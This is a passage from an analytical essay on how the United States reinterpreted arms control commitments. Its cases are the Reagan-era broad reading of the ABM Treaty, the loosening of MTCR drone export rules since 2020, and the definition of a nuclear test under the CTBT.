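America's allies were nearly as unhappy. Early in 1987 a State Department paper, Abramowitz's *Likely Reactions of NATO Allies to Official U.S. Adoption*, predicted that their response to a formal switch would be "uniformly negative". Most had endorsed SDI research only if it respected the treaty. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany had publicly supported the narrow reading, and Britain's foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, had urged the United States to keep to it. Britain and France also worried that a Soviet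 defence built in reply to SDI could easily neutralise their small nuclear forces.

According to Abramowitz, the allies would treat a switch as a decision to deploy, and thought any departure from the narrow reading should be negotiated with Moscow. Although they could not veto an American test, they could withhold political support for SDI and for the wider alliance, and the State Department took this seriously.

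### "Just do it"

By early 1987 Weinberger wanted to use the broad reading. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987) records his case to Reagan on 3 February. He hoped the United States could deploy its first space-based interceptors in 1993 or 1994, in 60 orbiting "garages" able to destroy about 2,000 weapons. He said that under the restrictive reading a planned experiment called Delta 181 had to aim for a near miss, which he called "a silly way to test".

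Reagan asked why they needed to go to Congress at all. "Just do it," he suggested, according to the meeting notes, which are not verbatim. Frank Carlucci, his new national security adviser, warned that if they surprised Congress, it could cut SDI's funding. Shultz supported the broad reading in principle, but pointed out that current appropriations language already confined the programme to the narrow reading. He wanted five or six months to study the negotiating record, later practice and the statements made to the Senate in 1972.

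Sofaer had asked for much the same. In *Whether a Proper Basis now Exists for Implementing the "Broad" View*, a memorandum written the day before the meeting, he called the legal work "substantially advanced, but still incomplete". Sixteen months earlier, McFarlane had told television viewers that the relevant terms were "very explicit". By May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Sofaer was telling Congress that the language was "ambiguous" and permitted more than one plausible interpretation. That claim is much weaker than McFarlane's, and it is hard to justify overturning thirteen years of official statements on that basis.

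According to the talking points for the next meeting, in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, leaked news of the first discussion had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the programme. He ordered consultations with Congress and the allies instead. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 261* also required the Defense Department to list, by 30 April, the first tests that would need the broad reading.

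### Whether the broad reading would have helped

The list was harder to draw up than Weinberger had suggested. He wanted to test kinetic interceptors, which destroy a missile by crashing into it. They looked a lot like the interceptor missiles that Article V(1) banned in space even under the broad reading. In March 1987 Nitze set out, in *Broad Interpretation*, what a lawyer would have to believe to approve such a test:

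1. The device was an interceptor in the ordinary sense, so it needed some feature that took it out of Article V(1). The Pentagon pointed to its guidance system, which homed in on infrared and ultraviolet light and did not use radar.
2. Infrared guidance therefore had to be an "other physical principle". But the United States had been working on an infrared-guided interceptor when it signed the treaty, and nobody had claimed then that the guidance exempted it.
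3. One new part had to turn the whole interceptor into a new kind of component. The two governments had discussed such hybrids in 1977 without reaching a conclusion.
4. If the interceptor was no longer an ABM interceptor, Article VI seemed to apply instead, and it prohibited giving other missiles the ability to stop strategic ones.
5. The satellite that launched the interceptor also had to count as something other than a launcher.

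Nitze tested this argument by imagining that the Soviet Union had made it. He asked whether the Soviets could ignore the treaty's limits on the number of Galosh interceptors around Moscow if they gave the interceptors new guidance. He thought it was common sense that they could not.

Months later, Weinberger still had no ruling. In *Requirement for a Legal Opinion on the Place of Kinetic Energy Systems*, he conceded that if kinetic devices were not based on "other physical principles", both readings prohibited testing them in space. Officials then asked Sofaer for an opinion by 15 January 1988, according to a note in his *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State* (1988). By then the administration had defended its reading for more than two years without knowing whether it allowed the test it most wanted.

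### How Congress held the government to the older reading

Alton Frye's *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (1986) describes how Nunn and other senators from both parties spent many months getting the negotiating records from a reluctant administration, which wanted them to accept the new reading without seeing the documents behind it. Nunn presented his findings in speeches in March 1987 and published a further analysis in May. He examined the ratification hearings, the parties' later conduct and the negotiating record, and rejected the broad reading on all three. Sofaer completed his own three-part study that year and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, still maintained that the record and later practice supported him.

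The two analyses did not settle the argument, but Nunn could back his with legislation. In late 1987 Congress limited SDI money to tests on the administration's existing schedule, all of which fitted the narrow reading, and Reagan signed the law. Members of Congress who disagreed with him about the treaty could therefore block tests outside the narrow reading by withholding money, without having to win in court.

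Domestic law thus stopped the US government from acting on its own reading of the treaty, which rarely happens in treaty disputes. The Soviet Union benefited from this check but could not have applied it itself.

Nunn also used the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union were about to conclude the treaty, which would eliminate a whole class of missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Delay Nuclear Weapons Treaty*, Nunn wrote to Reagan that he would demand the complete negotiating record unless the administration abandoned the legal doctrine behind its ABM position. Sofaer had argued that what officials told the Senate in 1972 did not necessarily bind a later president. If so, senators could no longer rely on testimony and would have to read six years of negotiating documents themselves.

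In May 1988 the Senate adopted a simpler solution, a condition that Senator Joseph Biden proposed and the Senate attached to its approval of the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty* reports that the condition required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at ratification. Any later dispute over its meaning would be settled under American law. Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican, called the measure "an unconditional surrender by the Administration".

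Reagan ratified the treaty but did not accept that the condition changed his powers. In a message of 10 June 1988, he said that the Senate could not use such a condition to alter the Constitution's division of rights and duties, but that he expected the disagreement to have no practical effect (Reagan Library, 1988). The condition bound only the United States, and only for that treaty, so it did not directly settle the meaning of the ABM Treaty. However, it made the method much harder for a future president to repeat.

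### The return in 1993 and the agreements of 1997

The dispute between the two governments remained unresolved. At their summit in December 1987, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev promised to observe the treaty "as signed in 1972", which each could interpret as supporting his own reading. President George H. W. Bush's administration maintained the legal claim but did not conduct a test that depended on it.

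In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct. The United States lost little by giving up the broad reading then, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Pentagon had shifted its focus from orbiting weapons to defense against shorter-range missiles, such as the Scuds Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War.

Defences against these missiles raised a new problem of interpretation. Article VI banned upgrading other interceptors to stop strategic missiles, but the treaty did not say how capable an interceptor had to be before it counted. Clinton's government negotiated an answer with Russia. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* sets out the main terms:

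- Interceptors slower than 3 kilometres per second fell outside the treaty, provided that neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres.
- Faster interceptors faced the same limit on test targets, and neither side could base them in space. Each country would still decide for itself whether they complied with the treaty.

These agreements gave both sides a line they could measure, which neither Sofaer's argument nor Nunn's had done. But they left the hardest cases to each government's judgement, so they would only have postponed some disputes over meaning.

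The parties signed on 26 September 1997, but the agreements never took effect. Senators had already insisted that changes to the ABM Treaty needed their approval. In the Congressional Record of the 1997 debate, a supporter of that demand called for a "legally binding mandate" to protect the Senate's role. Many Republican senators disliked the treaty and wanted no new limits on defences, and Clinton never submitted the agreements to them. The Senate had earlier defended its part in treaty-making against a president who wanted to loosen the treaty alone, and it now used the same power against a president who had negotiated a change with the other side.

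### Withdrawal, and whether the reinterpretation failed

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the threat of missile attack by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but did not claim that it was illegal. The Heritage Foundation's *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense* had earlier recommended withdrawal, arguing that countries should openly end a treaty that no longer suits them rather than bypass it. The foundation had defended the broad reading in *Weighing the Evidence* in February 1987.

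The Bush administration wanted to deploy a defence of the whole country, starting with land-based interceptors in Alaska, which even the broad reading had never permitted. Sofaer himself wrote in 1987 that Article I governed the deployment of any system. Even if his reading had prevailed completely, Bush would have needed either Russia's consent or a way out of the treaty. The withdrawal was therefore not a late victory for Reagan's side, although it left the United States free to test whatever it liked.

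The reinterpretation failed on its own terms. In eight years the United States conducted no tests that relied on it, and a later administration gave it up. There is little evidence that it added much to the pressure that, according to Weinberger, SDI put on the Soviet Union in negotiations, though its defenders could argue that it did.

Reagan did not withdraw from the treaty in large part because a Soviet exit would not have helped the United States, which Shultz said at the February 1987 meeting was the unanimous view of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under the broad reading, the United States could test more freely while limits on Soviet deployment stayed in force. By 2001, withdrawing openly had fewer drawbacks than disputing the treaty's wording, because Russia was much weaker and Bush had less reason to worry about what it would build in response.

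### The five questions

1. What did the text say? Article V(1) banned developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems. Agreed Statement D required discussion and agreement on limits for systems based on other physical principles, without saying in so many words whether a country could test them in space first.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? The United States loosened its own obligations, although it never acted on the new reading.
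3. How did the others respond? The Soviet Union rejected the reading within two weeks, and the NATO allies pressed Washington not to use it. The most effective resistance came from Congress.
4. What could each side withhold? Congress could withhold money for tests and approval of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union could withhold cuts in offensive weapons, or leave the treaty and build defences of its own.
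5. Where does it stand now? The United States abandoned the broad reading in 1993 and the treaty in 2002, so the meaning of Statement D no longer has any practical effect.

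## Drone exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime

In July 2020, the United States loosened its reading of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to restrain exports of missiles and large drones. It had spent about three years asking the 34 other members to relax the rule on drones. When they did not agree, it announced that it would apply the existing rule differently, and it loosened its reading twice more in 2025. The other members could act as a group only with US consent. In the dispute over missile defence, by contrast, the United States had a single treaty partner, which rejected its reading within two weeks.

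### What members promise

The United States, Canada, Japan and four European governments announced the regime in April 1987. They wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and members later extended this aim to missiles that could carry chemical or biological weapons. The regime now has 35 members, including Russia.

The MTCR's strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. A Pentagon working group proposed these figures in June 1983, according to a history quoted in Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A specialist at an American nuclear laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the 300 km figure on Korea, the most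 compact region where it expected such missiles to spread.

The MTCR's guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" Category I exports, whatever their purpose. A member may authorise them only on "rare occasions", after the buyer's government has given binding assurances, and must take responsibility for how the buyer uses them. Members may not export factories that make Category I items at all "until further notice". Category II covers less sensitive goods, including drones that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Members decide on these exports case by case.

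The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, falls well inside Category I. The US Air Force gives its payload as about 1,700 kg and its range as about 1,850 km, which are more than three times the payload threshold and about six times the range threshold. It cruises at less than 400 km/h and was not designed to deliver nuclear weapons, but the category is based on payload and range. Fighter jets would also qualify, but the guidelines exempt "manned aircraft". The United States could therefore sell F-15 fighters to Qatar without applying the regime's rules, but under those rules it was expected to presume against selling Qatar a much slower drone.

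Each member of the MTCR decides on export licences for itself, applying the guidelines at its "sovereign national discretion", according to the regime's handbook (MTCR, 2017). Members make collective decisions, such as changing the guidelines, by consensus. Under their "no undercut" policy, they all agree to refuse an export that any one of them has refused. The policy has no enforcement mechanism and depends on members trusting each other.

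In practice the presumption was strong but not absolute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States has exported Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all members of the regime. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such controls, noted in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (2020) that the United States had refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for drones that could carry large payloads.

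### From a proposal to a national policy

The United States presented a paper on drone exports at the regime's 2017 plenary. In March 2018 it proposed that members treat some slower Category I drones as Category II. Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, wrote in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that American officials argued for the change at five meetings of technical experts, two plenaries and two other meetings of the regime, and revised it several times to meet objections. He wrote that many members supported it, but "foot-dragging by some" prevented consensus. Ford did not name them, though his remark that a "bellicose geopolitical revisionist" could block even a sensible reform probably referred to Russia.

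On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted much the same change as national policy, saying it would treat a selected group of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. The group covered the Reaper, the older Predator and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. Cruise missiles and fast combat drones stayed under the presumption of denial, and officials would still examine each sale. President Joe Biden kept the policy.

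In January 2025, in his last weeks in office, Biden loosened a different part of the American rules. His memorandum gave officials more freedom to approve exports of Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the new guidance quoted in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025). The government did not publish a list of those partners. Australia and Britain seemed to qualify, and perhaps India, where Biden's national security adviser announced the change.

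The second Trump administration revisited drone exports in 2025. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that on 15 September the State Department said it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft. An American official told Reuters that the policy would make the United States the leading supplier of drones "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters also reported that the policy would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s.

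| Announced | What it covers | Stated basis | Presumption of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Drones slower than 800 km/h, except cruise missiles | A presumption can be overcome | Overcome in advance for the whole group |
| January 2025 | All Category I items, for selected partners | The buyer has strong export controls | Kept, with more discretion |
| September 2025 | Drones, with no published speed limit | Drones resemble fighter aircraft | No longer applied |

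### How well each justification fits the guidelines

Ford defended the 2020 policy by comparing the MTCR's presumption against exports to the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial, which prosecutors can overcome with evidence. He argued that a presumption that could not be overcome would simply be a rule, and that most governments had wrongly come to treat the MTCR's presumption as a ban. The guidelines partly support him. They flatly prohibit the export of factories but set only a presumption against the export of drones, and they leave the final decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

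But a prosecutor has to overcome the presumption of innocence separately for each defendant, whereas the United States declared the presumption against exports overcome for a whole group of drones before any buyer had applied. Ford could answer that officials would still judge each sale on its merits, but they would no longer start from the presumption against it that members had promised to apply. A policy designed to increase sales also seems unlikely to keep them to "rare occasions".

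In 2018 the United States proposed an amendment to give slow drones Category II treatment. After failing to get it, the United States concluded that the existing text allowed the same result. The earlier proposal also makes that reading harder to defend, a difficulty Australia had over compulsory pilots in the Torres Strait. A government can reasonably ask for clearer wording without admitting that the existing wording is against it. But Ford called the American proposal an attempt to change the controls, so it is hard to present it as a request for clarification.

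Biden's memorandum fits the guidelines best in its method. Under the guidelines, members should consider the buyer's missile and space programmes and its assurances about use, so a trustworthy buyer is a proper reason to approve a sale. Wilson and Swope also argue that the United States had long been stricter than the guidelines required, in effect turning a presumption of denial into a policy of denial. If so, part of the change removed restraint that the United States had imposed on itself and did not reinterpret the shared commitment.

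The memorandum also applied to missiles, which are more dangerous than the goods covered by either of Trump's changes. Its treatment of space rockets is especially contentious. The guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. That condition is hard to meet because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much the same technology as a long-range missile.

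The September 2025 decision has the weakest basis in the text. The guidelines exempt manned aircraft, and the definition of Category I mentions reconnaissance drones, so the drafters had plainly considered unmanned aircraft and decided to control them. The State Department said it would review drones such as the Reaper in a similar way to manned aircraft, under a general arms sales policy that takes proliferation into account. It did not claim that a Reaper is a manned aircraft, and the guidelines do leave procedure to national law. The new procedure would not conflict with the guidelines if officials still applied the presumption of denial to large drones, but according to CSIS, they are no longer subject to it.

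The comparison with fighters is a decent policy argument. A fighter can carry a heavier bomb than a Reaper and deliver it faster, and governments sell fighters without treating them as missiles. But that is a reason to amend the guidelines, which the United States had already tried to do.

### Whether the old rule cost American companies sales

Supporters of the changes say that new technology has made a rule written for 1980s missiles outdated. The evidence on the nuclear danger mostly favours them. Experts have worried for at least 25 years that a hostile state could turn drones into cruise missiles, though it is unclear whether any country has tried. The Congressional Research Service cites 2014 and 2018 reports from RAND, an American research institute, that downplayed this risk.

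Supporters also say the rule gave the market to less careful sellers. Press and expert reports name China and the UAE as exporters of Category I drones, although the UAE denied in 2018 that it produced or exported any. Karako argues that American refusals to sell drones encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own industries, and that Chinese drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes. If so, American restraint changed who sold the drones and reduced control over them after the sale.

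In his best-known example, he blames the MTCR for the fact that Ukraine was flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022. The example is weaker than it looks because the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so an American drone of the same size would have been in Category II, with no strong presumption against selling it. More generally, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, said in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones and that the new policy would not win markets that Chinese and Israeli companies already dominated.

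In 2023 Saudi Arabia, which the United States had turned down, agreed to buy the Akinci, a Turkish drone that can carry more than a tonne. Turkey is a member of the MTCR. China is not, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and Israel follows them without being a member, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The three main competitors had therefore all accepted the guidelines in some form, although Ford complained that the rules left countries outside the regime free to sell whatever they wished. American companies seem to have lost sales partly because other governments interpreted the same guidelines more permissively.

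Recent export totals do not settle whether the presumption of denial has shut U.S. drone makers out of the market. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of the world's military drone exports over the past few years, with the United States first, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Most U.S. shipments went to Ukraine, but as of late 2025 the United States had not been supplying it with large drones, for fear that Russia would capture the technology. Most U.S. exports were therefore probably small drones, which the presumption did not cover.

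### Whether others will claim the same freedom

The main objection is that other governments could use the American arguments to sell missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official who had worked on missile controls, warned in February 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to justify loosening them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies were increasingly using those too.

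He was partly right, because the United States itself extended its discretion to missiles seven years later. The argument has also developed as he feared. Karako reasons that missiles, like drones, are now ordinary weapons of war, and that the United States should deliberately spread them among its allies. Karako would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies. He argues that well-armed allies deter attacks and have less need for nuclear weapons, which is plausible. But his proposal shows that a reading first offered for slow drones is hard to limit to them.

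There is much less evidence that America's rivals have followed its example. Ford wrote that the worst proliferation came from North Korea, Iran and Chinese companies, none of which belongs to the regime or had waited for an American precedent. Russia is a member, and by early 2025 American officials were saying that it intended to share space technology with North Korea, but its war in Ukraine explains this far better than American drone policy does.

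After Biden's memorandum, Van Diepen warned that it would be harder to stop other countries from taking "the same 'national discretion' approach" to their own friends, especially under the label of space technology. *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (Flatoff, 2025) summarises his reasoning. Western governments had opposed the space programmes of Iran and North Korea on the grounds that space rockets and ballistic missiles were interchangeable, but the United States had now agreed to help some countries with space rockets while refusing to help them with missiles. This weakens the US position even if no other country copies its policy. If Russia sold Iran a rocket engine and called it help with launching satellites, the United States could still object that Iran is a dangerous buyer, but it could no longer object to the technology alone. Canada has a similar problem when Russia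 cites the article on ice-covered waters.

That would be a loss, because the regime has had some success. Even Karako credits it with slowing or reversing missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil.

Other critics cared more about the buyers than about the precedent. Senator Bob Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said the 2020 decision made it more likely that American weapons would go to governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had both carried out air strikes on civilian targets in Yemen.

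### Why the group could not answer

Under the consensus rule, any single member could block the American amendment between 2018 and 2020. After July 2020, the same rule meant that the group could not declare the new United States policy improper without American agreement. The lack of a collective decision therefore does not show that the other members accepted the new reading.

They could still have objected individually, as Singapore did over the Torres Strait. It is unclear whether any did. The Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association both followed the changes closely and mention no formal protest by any member, but governments can complain privately and the regime meets behind closed doors. Ford said many members had backed the proposal, which suggests that some welcomed the outcome, though a government can support an amendment and still dislike one member acting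 without it.

It is also unclear whether any other country has openly copied the American policy. Turkey agreed to sell the Akinci to Saudi Arabia three years after the first reinterpretation, but it may have decided for its own reasons that the presumption of denial could be overcome. In October 2026, China announced new export controls on drones and their parts, to take effect on 18 November. They are stricter for some risky items and looser for products in wide civilian use. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, reports that the commerce ministry cited China's non-proliferation commitments.

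Wilson and Swope suggest that the regime's members either find a way to reach consensus without Russia or form a new group that excludes it. If the remaining members still cannot agree, Wilson and Swope want the United States to reserve the right to act alone. Excluding Russia might have saved the 2018 amendment if Russia was the only real obstacle, but Ford's account does not establish that it was.

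### Sales and bills since September 2025

The Saudi purchase has moved more slowly than the announcement suggested. In May 2025 a spokesman for General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9, told Breaking Defense (2025) that a package under discussion could include up to 200 of the company's aircraft. By November the two sides were still negotiating, and the company was describing a package of up to 130 MQ-9Bs, a newer version, and up to 200 Gambit combat drones, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms talks with Saudi Arabia*. The State Department approved two large arms packages for Saudi Arabia in July and September 2026, but reports of them describe guided rockets, bombs and guidance kits. It is not clear whether Saudi Arabia has bought any MQ-9s.

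It is also doubtful that the September decision was much needed for that sale. The 2020 policy had already exempted the Reaper from the presumption of denial, and Breaking Defense's *US greenlights potential $1.96 billion MQ-9B drone deal for Qatar* (2025) reports that the United States approved a sale of eight MQ-9Bs to Qatar for $1.96 billion in March 2025. Karako's explanation for the later change is that the first Trump administration had left the details to the State Department's nonproliferation offices, whose process added delays and conditions. On this view, the 2025 decision mostly took the matter away from cautious officials. It may also have made it easier to export fast combat drones, which Ford had promised in 2020 to keep under the old presumption.

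The United States still applies the regime's thresholds in some of its export rules. The Commerce Department, which controls civilian and dual-use exports, relaxed its drone rules in January and August 2026. Both times it kept stricter controls on any drone that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026) and Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* (2026).

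Since all three changes were decisions of the executive, a later president could reverse them. Several members of Congress want to prevent that:

- The LEAD Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in July 2025, would require the government to treat reusable military drones as manned aircraft. The word "reusable" separates a Reaper from a cruise missile, which destroys itself. The bill had made no further progress by May 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *LEAD Act of 2025* (2025).
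- H.R. 3068, from Representatives Bill Huizenga and Michael McCaul, would end the presumption of denial for missiles as well as drones when the buyer is a close ally. The Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Huizenga, McCaul Introduce Legislation to Modernize Missile Technology Export Controls* says that the regime was never meant to hinder such transfers.
- In June 2026 Representative Ryan Zinke offered the LEAD Act's wording again as an amendment to another bill. Zinke (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would also separate drones from missile technology in agreements to produce them jointly with allies.

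The last provision could go further than Ford's argument allows, because joint production may mean exporting a factory. The guidelines prohibit that outright for Category I items, rather than setting a presumption of denial that can be overcome. A statute could bind American officials, but it could not change what the other members have agreed to since 1987.

These bills would hold future presidents to the looser reading of the MTCR, whereas in the 1980s Congress used its powers to hold a president to the stricter reading of a treaty. Embree and Fein (2026), writing for the Heritage Foundation in *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, want Congress to go further and remove most of the regime's controls from American law. They argue that the United States should be ready to leave arrangements that no longer serve it. Karako reaches a similar conclusion if the regime cannot be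 reformed. The State Department said in September 2025 that the MTCR "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy".

### The five questions

1. What did the text say? Members would presume strongly against exporting drones that could carry 500 kg for 300 km, and approve such exports only on rare occasions. Each government kept the final decision.
2. Who changed its meaning, and in which direction? The United States loosened its own obligations in 2020 and twice in 2025, under presidents of both parties. Unlike Reagan's government, it acted on its new reading, at least by approving the sale to Qatar.
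3. How did the others respond? Some members had blocked the amendment, but their response to the reinterpretation is mostly unknown. The consensus rule prevented any collective answer.
4. What could each side withhold? The other members could refuse to amend the guidelines, and could exercise less restraint in their own exports. Neither stopped an American sale. Congress can sometimes block individual sales, but the bills before it would loosen the rules further.
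5. Where does it stand now? The guidelines still contain the presumption, and the United States remains a member while declining to apply it to most large military drones. None of the bills to make that permanent is known to have become law.

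## What counts as a nuclear test under the test ban treaty

No government has announced a new reading of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in the dispute over small nuclear tests, whereas the United States announced each of its looser readings of the missile guidelines. The United States says Russia and China have secretly carried out tests that the treaty prohibits, and both deny it. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis".

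The UN General Assembly adopted the CTBT on 10 September 1996. The treaty bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. It is not yet in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. According to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, 187 states have signed the treaty, and eight of the 44, including the United States and China, have yet to ratify it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

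All three countries have signed, however. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while its ratification is pending. A nuclear explosion would be hard to reconcile with that duty. All three also say they observe voluntary moratoriums on testing.

### Subcritical, hydronuclear and full tests

A nuclear weapon depends on a chain reaction, in which an atom of plutonium or uranium splits and releases neutrons, some of which split more atoms. If 100 atoms split and each split causes 0.9 more on average, the next generation has 90 splits, the one after it has 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 splits in total. If each split instead causes 1.1 more, the hundredth generation has about 1.4 million splits. Physicists call the first reaction subcritical and the second supercritical.

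- In a subcritical experiment, chemical explosives compress a small amount of nuclear material, but the chain reaction never sustains itself. The United States does this openly, and the CTBT does not prohibit it.
- In a hydronuclear test, the reaction becomes slightly supercritical and stops while the yield, the energy it releases, is still tiny. The yield may equal only a few kilograms of TNT.
- A full test releases much more. China's explosion of 15 May 1995 had a yield of 85,000 to 110,000 tons.

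The American accusations concern hydronuclear tests and larger ones with yields of up to a few hundred tons. Whether the treaty bans the smallest of these depends on what its negotiators meant by "explosion".

### How the negotiators arrived at zero

When talks began in Geneva in January 1994, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states all said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but in private they bargained over which small tests it would still allow. The table draws on a history of the talks from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

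| State | Yield it first wanted to allow | When it accepted zero |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | August 1995 |
| Britain | About 45 kg | September 1995 |
| Russia | 10 tons | May 1996 |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | August 1995 |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons, if the others insisted on a limit | March 1996 |

The highest figure is about 280,000 times the lowest. The American figure came from a safety standard under which engineers called a warhead safe if an accident, such as a bullet hitting it, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kg. American officials described that limit as "zero", so the word already had a loose meaning before anyone agreed to it.

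The lack of a definition was deliberate. At first France, Russia, Britain and the United States all avoided defining an explosion, because ambiguity would leave room for low-yield tests. China wanted "strict, precise and clear-cut texts" and a ban on any weapon test that "releases nuclear energy". According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, China feared that it lacked the technology for hydronuclear tests, so an exemption for them would have helped its rivals more.

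The private bargaining collapsed in the summer of 1995. France announced in June that it would resume testing in the Pacific, and consumers in several countries boycotted French wine. News also leaked that the Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons. States without nuclear weapons made clear they would not accept a treaty with any threshold. On 4 August a panel of senior American scientists reported that tests below a thousand tons would add little to the safety of existing weapons.

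In 1994, officials used the difficulty of detecting very small tests as a reason to allow them. By 1995, opponents of these tests were responding that permitted hydronuclear tests would look much like prohibited weapons tests, making every dispute harder to settle.

France accepted a zero-yield limit on 10 August, and President Bill Clinton followed the next day, promising "a true zero yield ban". Both endorsed a short Australian draft, which became the treaty's wording. India had proposed a definition that covered "any release of nuclear energy" from compressing nuclear material, but Western diplomats derided it. The definition was flawed because it would have banned some fusion research but permitted explosions for civil engineering. Western delegations preferred to keep the Australian wording and agree on what it meant.

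### What Russia and China accepted

Britain stated that understanding most clearly in September 1995, when its ambassador said the treaty should not permit a test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Taken literally, this goes too far, because plutonium releases a little nuclear energy even in storage. The usual standard today is whether the chain reaction becomes supercritical. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiating parties understood the ban this way.

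China's acceptance of a zero-yield ban is well documented. In March 1996 it welcomed the other states' move to a treaty without thresholds. It also dropped its own phrase about releasing nuclear energy, because there seemed to be a common understanding by then that the Australian text meant zero yield. China would find it hard to argue now that the text permits small weapon tests. At that stage it still wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions, but the treaty's words "any other nuclear explosion" rule that out.

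Russia's acceptance is a little less clear. President Boris Yeltsin nodded and smiled in October 1995 while Clinton told reporters that they both supported a true zero. In April 1996 Yeltsin said that the leaders had agreed to ban "any size of test forever". His ambassador formally accepted on 14 May that explosions would be "banned forever and without any 'thresholds'".

However, the ambassador added that Russia had always opposed thresholds. Russia had been seeking permission for tests of up to 10 tons, so it may have thought that a treaty could have no threshold and still allow small experiments. This idea was plausible at the time. Arnett, reviewing the 1994 talks for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, found that every participant wanted a ban without a yield threshold, but that they had not settled whether it should cover hydronuclear experiments.

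Even so, the better reading is that Russia accepted a zero-yield ban. By May 1996 its diplomats had heard three other nuclear powers explain what the Australian text meant, and Yeltsin had explicitly endorsed the idea. If Russia thought hydronuclear tests remained lawful, it should have said so then. This record is also firmer evidence than the record in the missile defence dispute, because the main statements were public.

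### The accusations against Russia and China

In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not observing its nuclear testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. A reporter asked whether Russia was conducting tests with a nuclear yield or had only prepared its Arctic site for them. Ashley said only that it had the "capability", according to a policy paper from the Arms Control Association. About two weeks later, the agency said that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. The State Department repeated the charge in 2024, and Russia has denied it.

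Ashley also implied that China might not be complying. That August, a State Department compliance report said China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". It did not conclude that China had violated the treaty, and the phrase "tests or experiments" could include lawful subcritical experiments.

The United States made a much more specific charge on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020. He also said China was preparing for tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tons. Preparing for a test does not in itself violate the treaty. Germany and Sweden had tried to get preparations banned, but France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Australia lobbied against the idea and the negotiators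 dropped it.

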